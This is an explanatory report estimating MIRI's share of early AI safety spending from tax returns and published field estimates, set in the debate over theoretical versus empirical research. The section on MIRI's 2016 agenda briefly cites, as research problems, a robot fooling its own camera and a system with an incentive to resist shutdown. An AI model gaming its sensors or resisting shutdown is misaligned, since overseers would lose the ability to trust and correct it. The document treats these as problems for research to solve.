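# MIRI's share of early AI safety spending and its 2018 nondisclosure policy

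## MIRI and the dispute over theory in early AI safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In the 2010s its staff worked mainly on mathematical and conceptual questions about alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI system do what its designers want. In 2014 MIRI was one of two organisations that did nearly all AI safety work, and it remained one of the largest through 2019. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results internal by default.

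AI safety researchers now commonly complain that the early field theorised too much and ran too few experiments on machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data or trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. Checking this complaint requires knowing where the money and effort went, which is hard because MIRI was a large spender and much of its later work was never published.

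### The organisations

MIRI was small in 2014 and had announced its shift from outreach to research only the year before. It added two researchers in 2014 and four in 2015, according to Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, in a public Q&A in October 2016 (MIRI 2016).

The other organisation in 2014 was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which studied threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell launched at Berkeley in August 2016, studied machines that learn human preferences from people. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, had a safety team under Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, also had a safety team, and researchers at the two laboratories wrote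 papers together.

*Timeline of AI safety* dates much of the field's change to 2016, when CHAI launched, OpenAI's safety work picked up pace, and the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area. The field changed enough between 2014 and 2019 that a statement about "early AI safety" can be true for only part of that period.

### Theoretical and empirical research

Here, "theoretical research" means work that produces definitions, proofs or conceptual arguments, and "empirical research" means work based on experiments on trained machine-learning systems.

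MIRI's best-known theoretical result is logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published it in 2016. Someone who has never computed the trillionth digit of pi can sensibly give it a one in ten chance of being 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including that digit. Garrabrant and his colleagues imagined a market in which each statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and they treated the share's price as the statement's probability. They required that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. From that condition they proved that the prices converge over time and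 have many other properties one would want of probabilities.

The work did not involve training a model. A colleague said at the 2016 question session that Garrabrant had the idea while walking to work. The paper's algorithm is far too slow to use and was not offered as a product. Nate Soares (2018), writing for MIRI, valued the result as a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics, and so perhaps to how a real AI system might reason about mathematics.

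One example of empirical work is the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind. They showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the program then trained by trial and error to earn a high score from that network. In one demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, though nobody had written a rule for scoring them. The researchers could find out whether the method worked only by running it. The pseudonymous reviewer Larks, who read the field's output each year on behalf of donors, called it possibly the best paper of 2017 and admitted to having expected less of it (Larks, 2017, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, which covers research from 2017 despite its title).

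An organisation's name is a poor guide to whether its work was theoretical or empirical. *The Off-Switch Game*, one of the CHAI papers that Larks reviewed, is a formal model of a machine that treats a human's attempt to switch it off as evidence that being switched off is for the best. FHI employed philosophers, but it produced an experiment in which a second program learned to recognise catastrophic actions and oversaw a game-playing program in training. The researchers concluded that the approach would not scale, and Larks praised them for publishing a negative result. A paper about machine learning is also not necessarily empirical, which matters for MIRI in particular.

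### MIRI's agendas of 2014 and 2016

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. People now call it the agent foundations agenda because it concerns how an idealised reasoner should reason, make decisions and model a world that includes the reasoner. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who wrote it, started from three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying good goals for it, and ensuring it cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the questions they thought researchers could work on immediately fell under the first challenge. At the 2016 session, Soares named five large open problems from this programme, including reasoning well under logical uncertainty and predicting the behaviour of a reasoner smarter than oneself. He considered logical induction serious progress on two of the five, perhaps three.

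*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explains why it leaves experiments out. It covers only problems that are tractable, uncrowded and focused, and that can't be left for a precursor of the eventual AI system to solve. It grants that aligning a real smarter-than-human system would take a great deal of further work. But it argues that most of that work could hardly begin without a working design for such a system, whereas researchers could already study problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face.

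Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, summarized the resulting method at the 2016 session. She said that MIRI's researchers asked how one would achieve some outcome given a capability that nobody yet has, such as unlimited computing power, while a typical AI researcher asks how to build a practical system that achieves it.

By then Taylor was leading a second agenda. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that she, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the research team, would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. They would study what to do if techniques like those of current machine learning turned out to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason as broadly as a human. This assumption was deliberately pessimistic. A participant in a discussion under *MIRI update and fundraising case* explained that the agenda was based on the possibility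 that AGI might arrive soon and might be built with methods not much more principled than the deep learning of the day.

The agenda had eight problems, and the announcement illustrated most of them with simple examples. A classifier that has seen tanks only on cloudy days and empty landscapes only on sunny ones should flag a tank in sunshine as ambiguous and ask about it. A machine that learns what a burrito is from a hundred examples should make ordinary burritos, not tiny ones that barely fit the concept. A robot told to put a strawberry in a room should not fool its own camera instead. The other five problems were getting a system to report on its actions in a way that helps a human judge them, imitating humans safely, limiting side effects, getting a system to try less hard, and removing any incentive to resist shutdown. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky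 and colleagues, 2016) grouped the eight around two obstacles: specifying the right objective, and avoiding harm when the objective is slightly wrong.

Several of these sound testable on a neural network, and later researchers did test some of them. But MIRI's announcement described the project as theoretical work, with the advantage of a more obvious connection to mainstream AI than logical uncertainty or game theory had. If MIRI had carried out the agenda exactly as planned, it would have changed the subject of half its research but kept mostly the same method.

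It is also doubtful that the agenda went to plan. In August, MIRI (2016) told its supporters that splitting its time between the two agendas was the biggest change to its research plans. By October, Soares was describing the split as a natural consequence of hiring people with their own views, and he did not think the strategy had changed much. At the end of 2017, by which time Taylor had left, Larks reviewed MIRI's publications from that year and found that most were still agent foundations work, a smaller change of direction than the announcement had suggested. They included a theorem about two parties with different beliefs who must agree on goals for a shared AI, a second approach to assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and new expositions of MIRI's older work on decision theory.

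Larks considered the announced turn towards machine learning a mistake and valued agent foundations as work that hardly anyone outside MIRI would do, so the finding of continuity was not a complaint. Larks also disclosed having been a summer fellow at MIRI and having friends there. Someone with those sympathies might be quick to see continuity, but the papers are on record. The finding concerns what MIRI published, which by Larks's account left out a good deal of work in progress that its researchers had posted on a forum.

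### The claim that the field neglected experiments

The best evidence that the complaint is widespread comes from *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. There was no consensus on the last question, what mistakes the AI safety community had made, but over-reliance on theoretical argument was among the most common answers. The critics named in the part of the series on this question, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, include Adam Gleave, who does not find long, abstract investigation compelling, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who doubts that several mathematical programmes of recent years will end up helping with safety. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the state of the field, has a similarly sceptical passage about abstract work on decision theory by MIRI and like-minded independent researchers,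 though it addresses the plans current when it was written, not the record of 2014 to 2019.

The interviews record opinions about this history rather than measurements. The interviewer warned readers that the sample was not representative. Many of the 17 respondents criticised MIRI, and none was from MIRI. The interviewer had approached some of its staff, but none was available.

Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, defended the institute in the same series, arguing that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on in those years. He seems to accept that MIRI's work was theoretical but not that this was a mistake. A commenter on the post replied that some experiments could have been done well before the field turned to them, around 2021 by the commenter's estimate. The commenter's example is work by FAR AI, a research nonprofit that found ways to beat very strong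 Go-playing programs. The commenter thinks this work could have been done soon after Leela Zero, a freely available Go program, was released in 2017.

The 2017 human-preferences paper is an even clearer example, since it reports an experiment. But Hubinger's claim was about "general-purpose" systems, and a Go program and a simulated robot are both narrow. The disagreement is about whether experiments on narrow systems could have taught anyone much about general ones.

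Both sides were already arguing about a version of this in 2016. Bensinger acknowledged at the question session that Open Philanthropy's research advisers did not expect MIRI's work on logical uncertainty or decision theory to bear on safety. Soares traced part of the gap to his disagreement with Christiano, one of those advisers, over how hard it would be to align a system without a correct, principled theory of how it does its abstract reasoning. If that is very hard, the theory has to come first. MIRI had argued along these lines in *MIRI’s Approach*, writing that trial and error had produced many useful applications of neural networks, but that for a superintelligent agent one wants unusually high confidence before the first test. Soares still held in 2018 that even large gains in the robustness of current systems would leave an AGI of the same kind too opaque to align.

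Richard Ngo (2026), who worked at OpenAI, raises a different objection in *What just happened*. He dates the start of the empirical turn to about the time of OpenAI's founding, some five years earlier than the commenter on the interviews does. He concedes that Christiano was right to expect AGI from methods much like existing ones, but disputes that the turn did much for safety. He argues that the work on human preferences led through a series of papers to ChatGPT, and so mainly sped up the technology that worried the researchers who did it. He now favours agent foundations as a way to understand and align neural networks that companies will build in any case.

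Ngo's dates suggest that the complaint may be partly wrong about the history. Larks counted about 95 papers in 2017 that addressed problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of research questions about machine-learning systems by Amodei and others. That is a large number for a supposedly neglected subject. However, the count gives little indication of how many papers contained experiments, and Larks thought that much work of this general kind made current systems safer without addressing the larger problem.

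MIRI's share of the money bears on all of these positions. If MIRI accounted for half of the field's spending in some year and nearly all its research was theoretical, then theory took close to half of the money even before counting anyone else's work, and the critics have a strong case about the balance of the field. If the share was a tenth, the same papers show only that one institute preferred theory, and the balance depended on what OpenAI, DeepMind and the universities were doing. Timing also matters, because Hubinger's defence applies better to money spent on theory in 2014 than in 2019, when language models were already improving fast. If MIRI's share fell steeply over the period, that would support Ngo's account of a field that adopted the laboratories' way of working.

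So one needs to know MIRI's share of spending in each year and what the money bought. Larks went through the publications to find out what it bought, but readers can no longer do that for the years after 2017.

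## What MIRI spent from 2014 to 2019

A US nonprofit must report its income and expenses to the tax authority every year on a return called Form 990, which anyone can read. MIRI's total spending is therefore public even for the years when it kept most of its research internal. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the investigative newsroom's database of nonprofit returns, has these figures for 2014 to 2019, in millions of dollars:

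| Year | Expenses | Salaries (part of expenses) | Contributions | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 1.24 | 2.19 |
| 2015 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 1.76 | 0.95 | 2.28 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 2.12 | 1.17 | 5.85 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 3.66 | 1.94 | 5.52 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 6.05 | 3.21 | 4.55 | 8.62 |
| Total | 16.20 | 8.33 | 21.01 | |

The salaries column is the sum of executive pay and other wages. It excludes benefits and payroll taxes, so it understates what MIRI spent on its staff.

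MIRI spent $16.2M over the six years, about 60% of it in 2018 and 2019. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the institute began to withhold many of its results in early 2017. By then it had spent $4.4M, or 27% of the six-year total, so its earlier papers can't be used to judge the other 73%.

### Money raised and money spent

Donors gave MIRI $21.0M over the same period, nearly $5M more than it spent. Most of the gap opened in 2017, when MIRI took in $5.9M and spent $2.1M. Contributions fell in both 2018 and 2019, while spending rose to almost three times its 2017 level. Spending is a better guide than contributions to how much work MIRI did in a given year.

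MIRI built up its reserves partly on purpose. In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) raised its reserve target from one year's spending to a year and a half, citing its growth. A year later, MIRI (2018) described its rule of thumb as raising enough each year to pay for the next. An organisation that follows this rule while growing quickly will always take in more than it spends. MIRI's net assets rose from $1.8M at the end of 2013 to $8.6M at the end of 2019, though saved donations don't explain all of the change. In 2019, MIRI spent $1.3M more than it took in, but its net assets fell by only $0.3M, probably because its investments or cryptocurrency had gained value.

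Multi-year grants can cause a similar distortion. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75M in October 2017, and a list of grants by award date would put all of that money in 2017, although MIRI received it in three yearly instalments. The tax returns seem to count each instalment in the year MIRI received it. MIRI reported raising $5,849,500 in 2017, counting only the first $1.25M of the grant, and the contributions on that year's return are within about $3,000 of this figure.

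The two sets of accounts differ more for 2018. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) put spending at just over $3.75M, against $3.66M on the return. MIRI explained that formal accounts treat an office renovation as an asset that loses value over time, so they don't count the cost as an expense when MIRI pays the builders. A difference of 2% or 3% hardly matters when the size of the whole field is uncertain.

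### MIRI's funders

Open Philanthropy was MIRI's largest funder from 2016 on, although it was sceptical at first. In 2016 it considered giving $1.5M a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It first asked its technical advisers and eight outside academics to review some of MIRI's recent results, all from the agent foundations programme. The reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive, and the advisers doubted its importance for safety. Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000. It gave even that much partly because it was unsure of its assessment, and because MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did.

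A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI far more. Its page on the new grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), attributes the change of mind largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical of the research on balance, but it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) adds that the money depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

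Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI in these years were as follows.

| Awarded | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | General support | The following year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support | $1.25M in each of 2017, 2018 and 2019 |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Retraining programmers and others for AI safety work | Stipends for three to six months each |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support | Two years, 2019 and 2020 |

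The last of these grants was originally $2,112,500, as MIRI (2019) announced in April. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) notes that the funder added money in November; by subtraction, the addition was $540,000. MIRI expected about $2.31M from Open Philanthropy in 2019, made up of the last instalment of the 2017 grant and half of the original 2019 grant. It received the other half, about $1.06M, in 2020.

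Open Philanthropy's payments add up to about $5.5M for 2016 to 2019, or $6.0M if the whole November increase arrived before the end of the year. That is between 26% and 29% of all contributions to MIRI since 2014. Open Philanthropy's share was about a fifth in 2017 and about half in 2019, so MIRI came to depend on it much more than the average suggests.

Cryptocurrency accounts for much of the 2017 peak, making up about 42% of that year's contributions. An anonymous donor gave $1.01M in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum, gave about $765,000. Christian Calderon gave about $368,000 in bitcoin, and three professional poker players gave about $296,000. Without any cryptocurrency, MIRI would still have raised some $3.4M, 50% more than in 2016. Many of the gifts came during a market high in December 2017, and MIRI later judged that year an outlier.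 Cryptocurrency fell to 23% of contributions in 2018.

The rest came from a few other large donors and several hundred smaller ones. MIRI counted 745 contributors in 2017 and 637 in 2018. It didn't report how much the small donors gave in total, but it listed its largest gifts, and subtracting those leaves about $2.0M in each year. The gifts subtracted for 2017 are the Open Philanthropy instalment, the four cryptocurrency gifts and $200,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival. For 2018 they are $1.4M from Open Philanthropy, $1.02M from another anonymous donor, $529,000 in two grants recommended by the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donors' money, and $115,000 from the gambling company PokerStars. Some of the remainder may have come from large donors MIRI didn't list, so small donors gave at most about $2.0M each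 year.

On these figures, MIRI had a fairly steady base of ordinary supporters, and a handful of large gifts produced most of the swings. The year-end fundraisers fit this pattern. MIRI raised $2.5M from 358 donors in the 2017 fundraiser and $0.95M, less than 40% as much, from 345 donors in the 2018 one.

Giving was weaker again in the 2019 fundraiser. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists changes in US tax law and fewer offers of matching funds among the possible causes. MIRI still received large grants that year, including $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

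### Research and other costs

MIRI spent this money on workshops, books and office rent as well as research, and the salaries on its tax returns include those of operations staff. Only the research spending counts toward the cost of its unpublished work.

The clearest breakdown of MIRI's budget is for 2020, the year after this period. MIRI (2019) expected to spend $6.8M, and Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, explained the main items in reply to questions online. MIRI budgeted $3.56M for research personnel, mostly salaries and related costs for existing staff but also interns and contractors, and another $0.51M for researchers it hoped to hire. It budgeted $1.4M for general staff and about $0.8M for what it called the cost of doing business, which included insurance, software and legal fees. Just over half of that $0.8M was rent. The remaining $0.5M or so was presumably for workshops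 and similar programmes.

Research personnel thus came to about 60% of the 2020 budget. If MIRI divided its money the same way in 2018 and 2019, it spent about $5.8M on research personnel, out of $9.7M in total over those two years. The true figure for 2018 may be lower because MIRI had unusual costs that year. It spent about $300,000 to secure, renovate and furnish a new office, whose landlord wanted a tenant two months before MIRI could move in. It also spent much more than before on recruitment.

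Some of these recruitment costs are hard to classify. MIRI paid about $170,000 for nine research interns, partly to do research and partly so that it could decide whether to hire them. It ran eight free workshops, called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, to introduce programmers to the subject and find job candidates. Of the 2018 participants, one joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, and several others went to work for other safety organisations. MIRI also passed on $54,000 in grants to two people who were retraining for safety work, one of whom then joined the Partnership on AI. All of this was AI safety spending by any ordinary definition, but only a fraction of it could have led to a research result, published or not.

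AI Impacts, a research group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI, is a further complication. It worked independently of MIRI, but MIRI housed it and handled its money. Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $100,000 over two years through MIRI, renewing support that began in December 2016. MIRI left money earmarked for the group out of its 2018 fundraising figures, and Bourgon left the group out of his spending estimates.

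Neither MIRI nor Open Philanthropy stated whether the tax returns include this money. They probably do, because a Form 990 normally covers everything a legal entity receives and spends, including projects it hosts. Two comparisons weakly support this. The 2018 return shows about $0.4M more in contributions than MIRI's own total for the year. In 2019, Bourgon expected MIRI to spend less than $6M without AI Impacts, and the return shows $6.05M. But MIRI attributed such differences to how it tracked donations, and the two totals for 2017 agree almost exactly. That match would be unexpected if the return included a group that MIRI's total left out.

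The error is probably small either way. Open Philanthropy's grant works out at $50,000 a year, or about 1.4% of MIRI's 2018 expenses, although AI Impacts may have had other donors. The main risk is that someone estimating the size of the field will double count AI Impacts by adding it as a separate organisation and also taking MIRI's expenses straight from the returns.

### The growth after 2017

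Until 2017 MIRI tended to spend less than it had planned. By its own count it spent $1.73M in 2016, when it had forecast $1.83M. In 2017 it spent slightly less than the low end of its forecast range. The largest deviation from that forecast came from the departure of the researchers who had been working on its machine-learning agenda.

In December 2017, MIRI announced a plan to hire around ten more researchers within two years, most of them software engineers who could help run its planned experiments. It had previously meant to grow slowly to a budget of $3M to $4M and stay there, with 13 to 17 research staff. Two engineers had already joined: Jesse Liptrap, who had spent four years at Google, and Nick Tarleton, formerly the lead architect at a search startup. MIRI said that people were easier to find for this work than for agent foundations, where it had needed recruits whose sense of what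 was worth studying closely matched MIRI's.

MIRI hired slightly fewer people than it had planned and spent far more. By December 2019 it had added eight research staff and expected a ninth in February, for a research team of 20. In 2017 it had forecast a 2019 budget of $3.5M if it hired ten people. It raised that forecast to $4.8M by November 2018 and eventually spent $6.05M.

Bourgon attributed the increase since 2017 mostly to a doubling of the staff, which had reached 30 by the end of 2019. This accounts for much of the rise from $2.1M, but it can't explain why MIRI exceeded its planned spending by $2.5M, because the plan already included more research hires than MIRI made. Spending nearly tripled while the headcount doubled, so MIRI was spending over 40% more per person than in 2017. Salaries account for just over half of the increase between 2017 and 2019. The rest includes benefits,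 payroll taxes, the new office and the workshops.

Better pay was one reason for the higher cost per person. Some of MIRI's staff had asked for low salaries to save the institute money, but after the donations of 2017 MIRI decided this no longer made sense. Executive director Nate Soares's pay rose from $70,000 in 2017 to about $128,000 in 2019, according to ProPublica. MIRI also became willing to pay senior engineers closer to what they could earn elsewhere. In 2018 it hired Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the programming language Haskell, and in 2019 it paid him about $429,000. That was nearly three times the pay of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 7% of the institute's spending that year.

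Kmett's project was to improve programming languages so that programs could be both fast and provably reliable. By late 2019 a significant portion of MIRI's work was in Haskell, which few people use to train machine-learning models. Some of the money behind MIRI's growth therefore paid for software engineering rather than mathematical theory or experiments on trained models, so not all of its research salaries count as spending on theory.

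## What fraction of the field's spending went to MIRI

MIRI accounted for about half of all AI safety spending in 2014 and 2015, about a quarter in 2016, and between a fifth and a quarter in 2017. The figures for 2018 and 2019 are much less certain. A reasonable central guess is a fifth in 2018 and a quarter in 2019, but the 2019 share could have been anywhere from 17% to 42%, depending mostly on how many safety researchers the AI companies employed and how much each one cost.

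### Farquhar's estimate for 2014 to 2017

The field totals for the first four years come from Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). It first appeared on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. AI Impacts posted a copy on 20 February 2017.

Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk of a superintelligent machine causing a catastrophe for humanity. He included a project if it described itself as AI safety or if people in the field pointed him to it. For organisations that also did other things, he used their mix of projects to estimate how much of their work was on AI safety. He left out mainstream computer science on related subjects, such as proving that a program meets its specification, because its relevance and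 budgets were hard to establish. He also left out policy work on the near-term effects of AI. By 2016 he was counting more than 50 organisations.

AI companies did not publish what they spent on safety, so Farquhar asked some of their researchers, and some people outside the companies, how much time individuals spent on it. He assumed each full-time researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. He thought DeepMind had the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, and OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google AI lab, had 0.5 to 1.5 each, for a total of four to seven.

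Farquhar tried to count money in the year when the work happened, which made a large difference for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit. FLI had received $10M from Elon Musk to give to researchers, and it awarded its first grants in 2015. University money usually takes months to reach the people doing the research, so he assumed that the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

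Farquhar also tried not to count money twice when one organisation passed it to another. For example, Musk and Open Philanthropy funded a centre for AI strategy research at Oxford through FLI. According to AI Impacts' copy, he listed the centre as a project of FHI rather than FLI, and he may have missed other cases because there was so much regranting.

The percentages below come from dividing the expenses on MIRI's tax returns by Farquhar's totals for the field, as neither Farquhar nor ProPublica calculated MIRI's share. In 2014, for example, MIRI spent $0.948M and the field spent $1.75M, so MIRI's share was 54%. The last two columns repeat the calculation for technical research alone, leaving out strategy, ethics, outreach and training in reasoning skills. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

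| Year | MIRI's expenses | Field total | MIRI's share | Technical total | MIRI's share of technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 54% | 0.95 | 100% |
| 2015 | 1.65 | 3.28 | 50% | 2.35 | 70% |
| 2016 | 1.76 | 6.56 | 27% | 4.66 | 38% |
| 2017 | 2.12 | 10.5 (forecast) | 20% | 5.66 (forecast) | 38% |

Farquhar's figures and MIRI's tax returns agree closely, which suggests that they measure the same thing and that a figure from one can be divided by a figure from the other. Farquhar put MIRI's 2016 budget at $1.75M, and the return shows $1.76M. His figures for technical spending by nonprofits, a category that he said contained only MIRI, match the returns to the nearest $10,000 in 2014 and 2015. So he must have counted MIRI's entire budget, including its office staff and outreach, as technical research.

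This makes the technical shares somewhat too high. The 100% for 2014 is certainly too high, because Farquhar counted all of FHI's spending as strategy while noting that FHI did some technical work. Still, MIRI accounted for a much larger share of technical spending than of the field's total spending, and its technical share hardly changed between 2016 and 2017.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

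MIRI's share for 2014 depends almost entirely on how much of FHI's spending is counted as AI safety, because FHI also studied other threats to humanity. Farquhar's total for that year is MIRI's budget plus $0.80M for FHI. Halving the FHI figure would raise MIRI's share to 70%, and doubling it would lower the share to 37%.

The least reliable figure for 2016 is the cost per industry researcher. Doubling it to $600,000 raises the field total by $1.2M, to $7.8M, if the companies had four researchers, and by $2.1M, to $8.7M, if they had seven. MIRI's share then falls to 23% or 20%, respectively. The change is modest because industry made up only about a quarter of the 2016 total.

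Farquhar's industry figure may also be too high. He put industry spending in 2016 at $1.6M, enough for just over five researchers for a full year at $300,000 each. But most of DeepMind's safety researchers joined right at the end of 2016. If he charged a full year's cost for them, the true total was lower and MIRI's share was a little above 27%.

The dating of FLI's grants could matter more. Farquhar counts $1.22M of technical research at universities in 2016, most of it funded by FLI. If FLI paid for all of it, his schedule implies about $3.3M in technical grants. Counting them by award date would put the whole $3.3M in 2015, making MIRI's share 25% in 2015 and 33% in 2016, instead of 50% and 27%. Farquhar's dating is better for measuring how much research people did each year, but it makes MIRI look more dominant in 2015 because it counts some of the money already awarded to other researchers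 in later years.

Farquhar wrote that budgets for AI strategy grew by about 20% in 2016, but his breakdown shows them rising from $0.93M to $1.50M, or 61%. If 20% is right, the field's total spending for 2016 drops to about $6.2M and MIRI's share rises to 29%.

Farquhar gave two totals for 2017, $10.5M in a chart and $9.1M in the breakdown by type of work. Most of the difference is the $1M he assumed would be spent by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills and had close ties to the AI safety community. He had left nearly all of the center's spending out of the totals for earlier years, although it spent $920,000 in 2015. The smaller 2017 total is therefore more comparable with those years, and it gives MIRI a 23% share. On that basis, MIRI's share fell by about four percentage points between 2016 and 2017, rather than the seven implied by the larger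 total. If he had included the center's spending in the 2015 total, MIRI's share that year would have been 39%.

The 2017 figures were also a forecast from the start of the year, and Farquhar called them a very loose guess. He had not asked the new university centres how fast they expected to hire. He left out FLI's next round of grants and a centre that the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning, but he also expected slower growth if the centres had trouble hiring. He was nearly right about MIRI. He forecast $2.08M for technical nonprofits, and MIRI spent $2.12M.

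None of these corrections changes the overall conclusion for 2016. MIRI's share would have been half that year only if the field had spent just $3.5M, little more than half of Farquhar's total, and a tenth only if he had missed $11M of spending. The conclusion is less secure for 2014 and 2015, because a single decision about how to treat FHI, the rationality centre or the grants changes MIRI's share by ten percentage points or more.

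### Budgets in 2018 and 2019

Farquhar's series stops at 2017, and nobody seems to have published an estimate using the same method for the next two years. Larks collected budgets for the reviews of 2018 and 2019, mostly by asking the organisations, and these make such an estimate possible.

The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The planned figures are the organisations' own estimates from late 2018. The Cambridge centre and the Global Priorities Institute reported their spending in pounds, converted here at $1.30 to the pound. Their figures cover twelve-month periods that span two calendar years.

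| Organisation | Spent in 2018 | Planned for 2019 | Spent in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 3.66 | 4.8 | 6.05 |
| CHAI | 1.45 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| Ought | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
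| AI Impacts | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Ought was a San Francisco nonprofit that tested whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into small ones that are easy to check. By then, the Effective Altruism Foundation was spending nearly all its money on research into how advanced AI might lead to very bad outcomes. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the institutes at Cambridge also worked on asteroids, nuclear war and other dangers, and the Global Priorities Institute mostly did philosophy.

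MIRI spent about three times as much as CHAI in 2019 and six times as much as Ought. It spent a quarter more than it had planned, while CHAI spent a third less than expected. Larks described MIRI as the largest organisation devoted purely to AI alignment, and thought at the end of 2018 that only FHI might have a bigger budget.

The main gap in the table is FHI, which did not answer Larks's questions about money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded it $13.4M over three years, an average of about $4.5M a year, to be spent largely on AI safety. FHI had other income and did other work, so its AI safety spending could have been higher or lower than that.

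Some of the organisations that Larks reviewed should not be added to the total. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave away $1.6M in the year to November 2019, but $600,000 of that went to MIRI and is already in MIRI's budget. The tax returns may also include AI Impacts, whose money MIRI handled, so the totals below do not count it separately.

### Adding the AI companies

The companies' spending is harder to estimate than the nonprofits', and it matters more than it did in 2016. In September 2018, a researcher who kept a list of people in the field counted 37 who focused on safety, excluding MIRI's staff, and another 38 who worked on it part-time. A member of CHAI thought that its Berkeley branch had the equivalent of 8 to 11 alignment researchers that year. That leaves 26 to 29 full-time people for FHI, Ought, other universities and all the companies together. The companies probably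 had about 15 of them, and at most about 25 unless many of the part-timers also worked there.

The cost per person is also a guess. Farquhar's $300,000 is a reasonable minimum. Competition for machine-learning researchers pushed salaries up in these years, and later estimates of the full cost of an employee range from about $400,000 at DeepMind to $600,000 at OpenAI. Computing for experiments on large models could add a good deal more.

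The low total for each year includes only MIRI, CHAI, Ought, half of FHI's yearly grant money and a few industry researchers. The middle total adds the rest of FHI's grant money, the Effective Altruism Foundation, and half the spending of both the Cambridge centre and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. It also includes an estimated $1M a year for researchers with FLI grants, since some of the first round was still unspent and a second round in 2018 gave $2M to ten people. The high total adds the other half of the two risk institutes' spending and, for 2019, the Global Priorities Institute.

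| | Low total | Middle total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers in 2018 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| Industry researchers in 2019 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Cost of each | $300,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Field total, 2018 | $10.2M | $18.5M | $28.1M |
| **MIRI's share, 2018** | **36%** | **20%** | **13%** |
| Field total, 2019 | $14.3M | $24.3M | $35.7M |
| **MIRI's share, 2019** | **42%** | **25%** | **17%** |

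The numbers of industry researchers and their costs are assumptions, and they account for most of the spread. In 2019 the high total exceeds the low one by $21M, of which $15M is industry. The number of institutes included matters less because most were small. Access to the companies' 2019 staff lists could narrow the range more than any further study of the nonprofits.

The count of researchers gives a rough check on the middle estimate for 2018. MIRI had 11 research staff at the end of 2017 and 19 two years later, so it may have had about 15 at the time of the count. That would be 29% of the full-time researchers, or 21% if each part-timer counts as half a person. Both figures may overstate MIRI's share, since the 37 mostly had doctorates or the equivalent and some of MIRI's new engineers presumably did not. But they suggest that a share of about a fifth is roughly right.

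MIRI's share of spending on technical research was even higher, at 30% of about $20M in 2019. That total excludes the strategy and risk institutes and half of FHI's grant money, and keeps the middle assumption about industry.

MIRI would have accounted for half of all spending in 2019 only if the field had spent $12.1M in total, which is below the low estimate. For its share to be a tenth, the total would have to be $60.5M. That is well above the high estimate, though a broad enough definition of AI safety could give a total that large.

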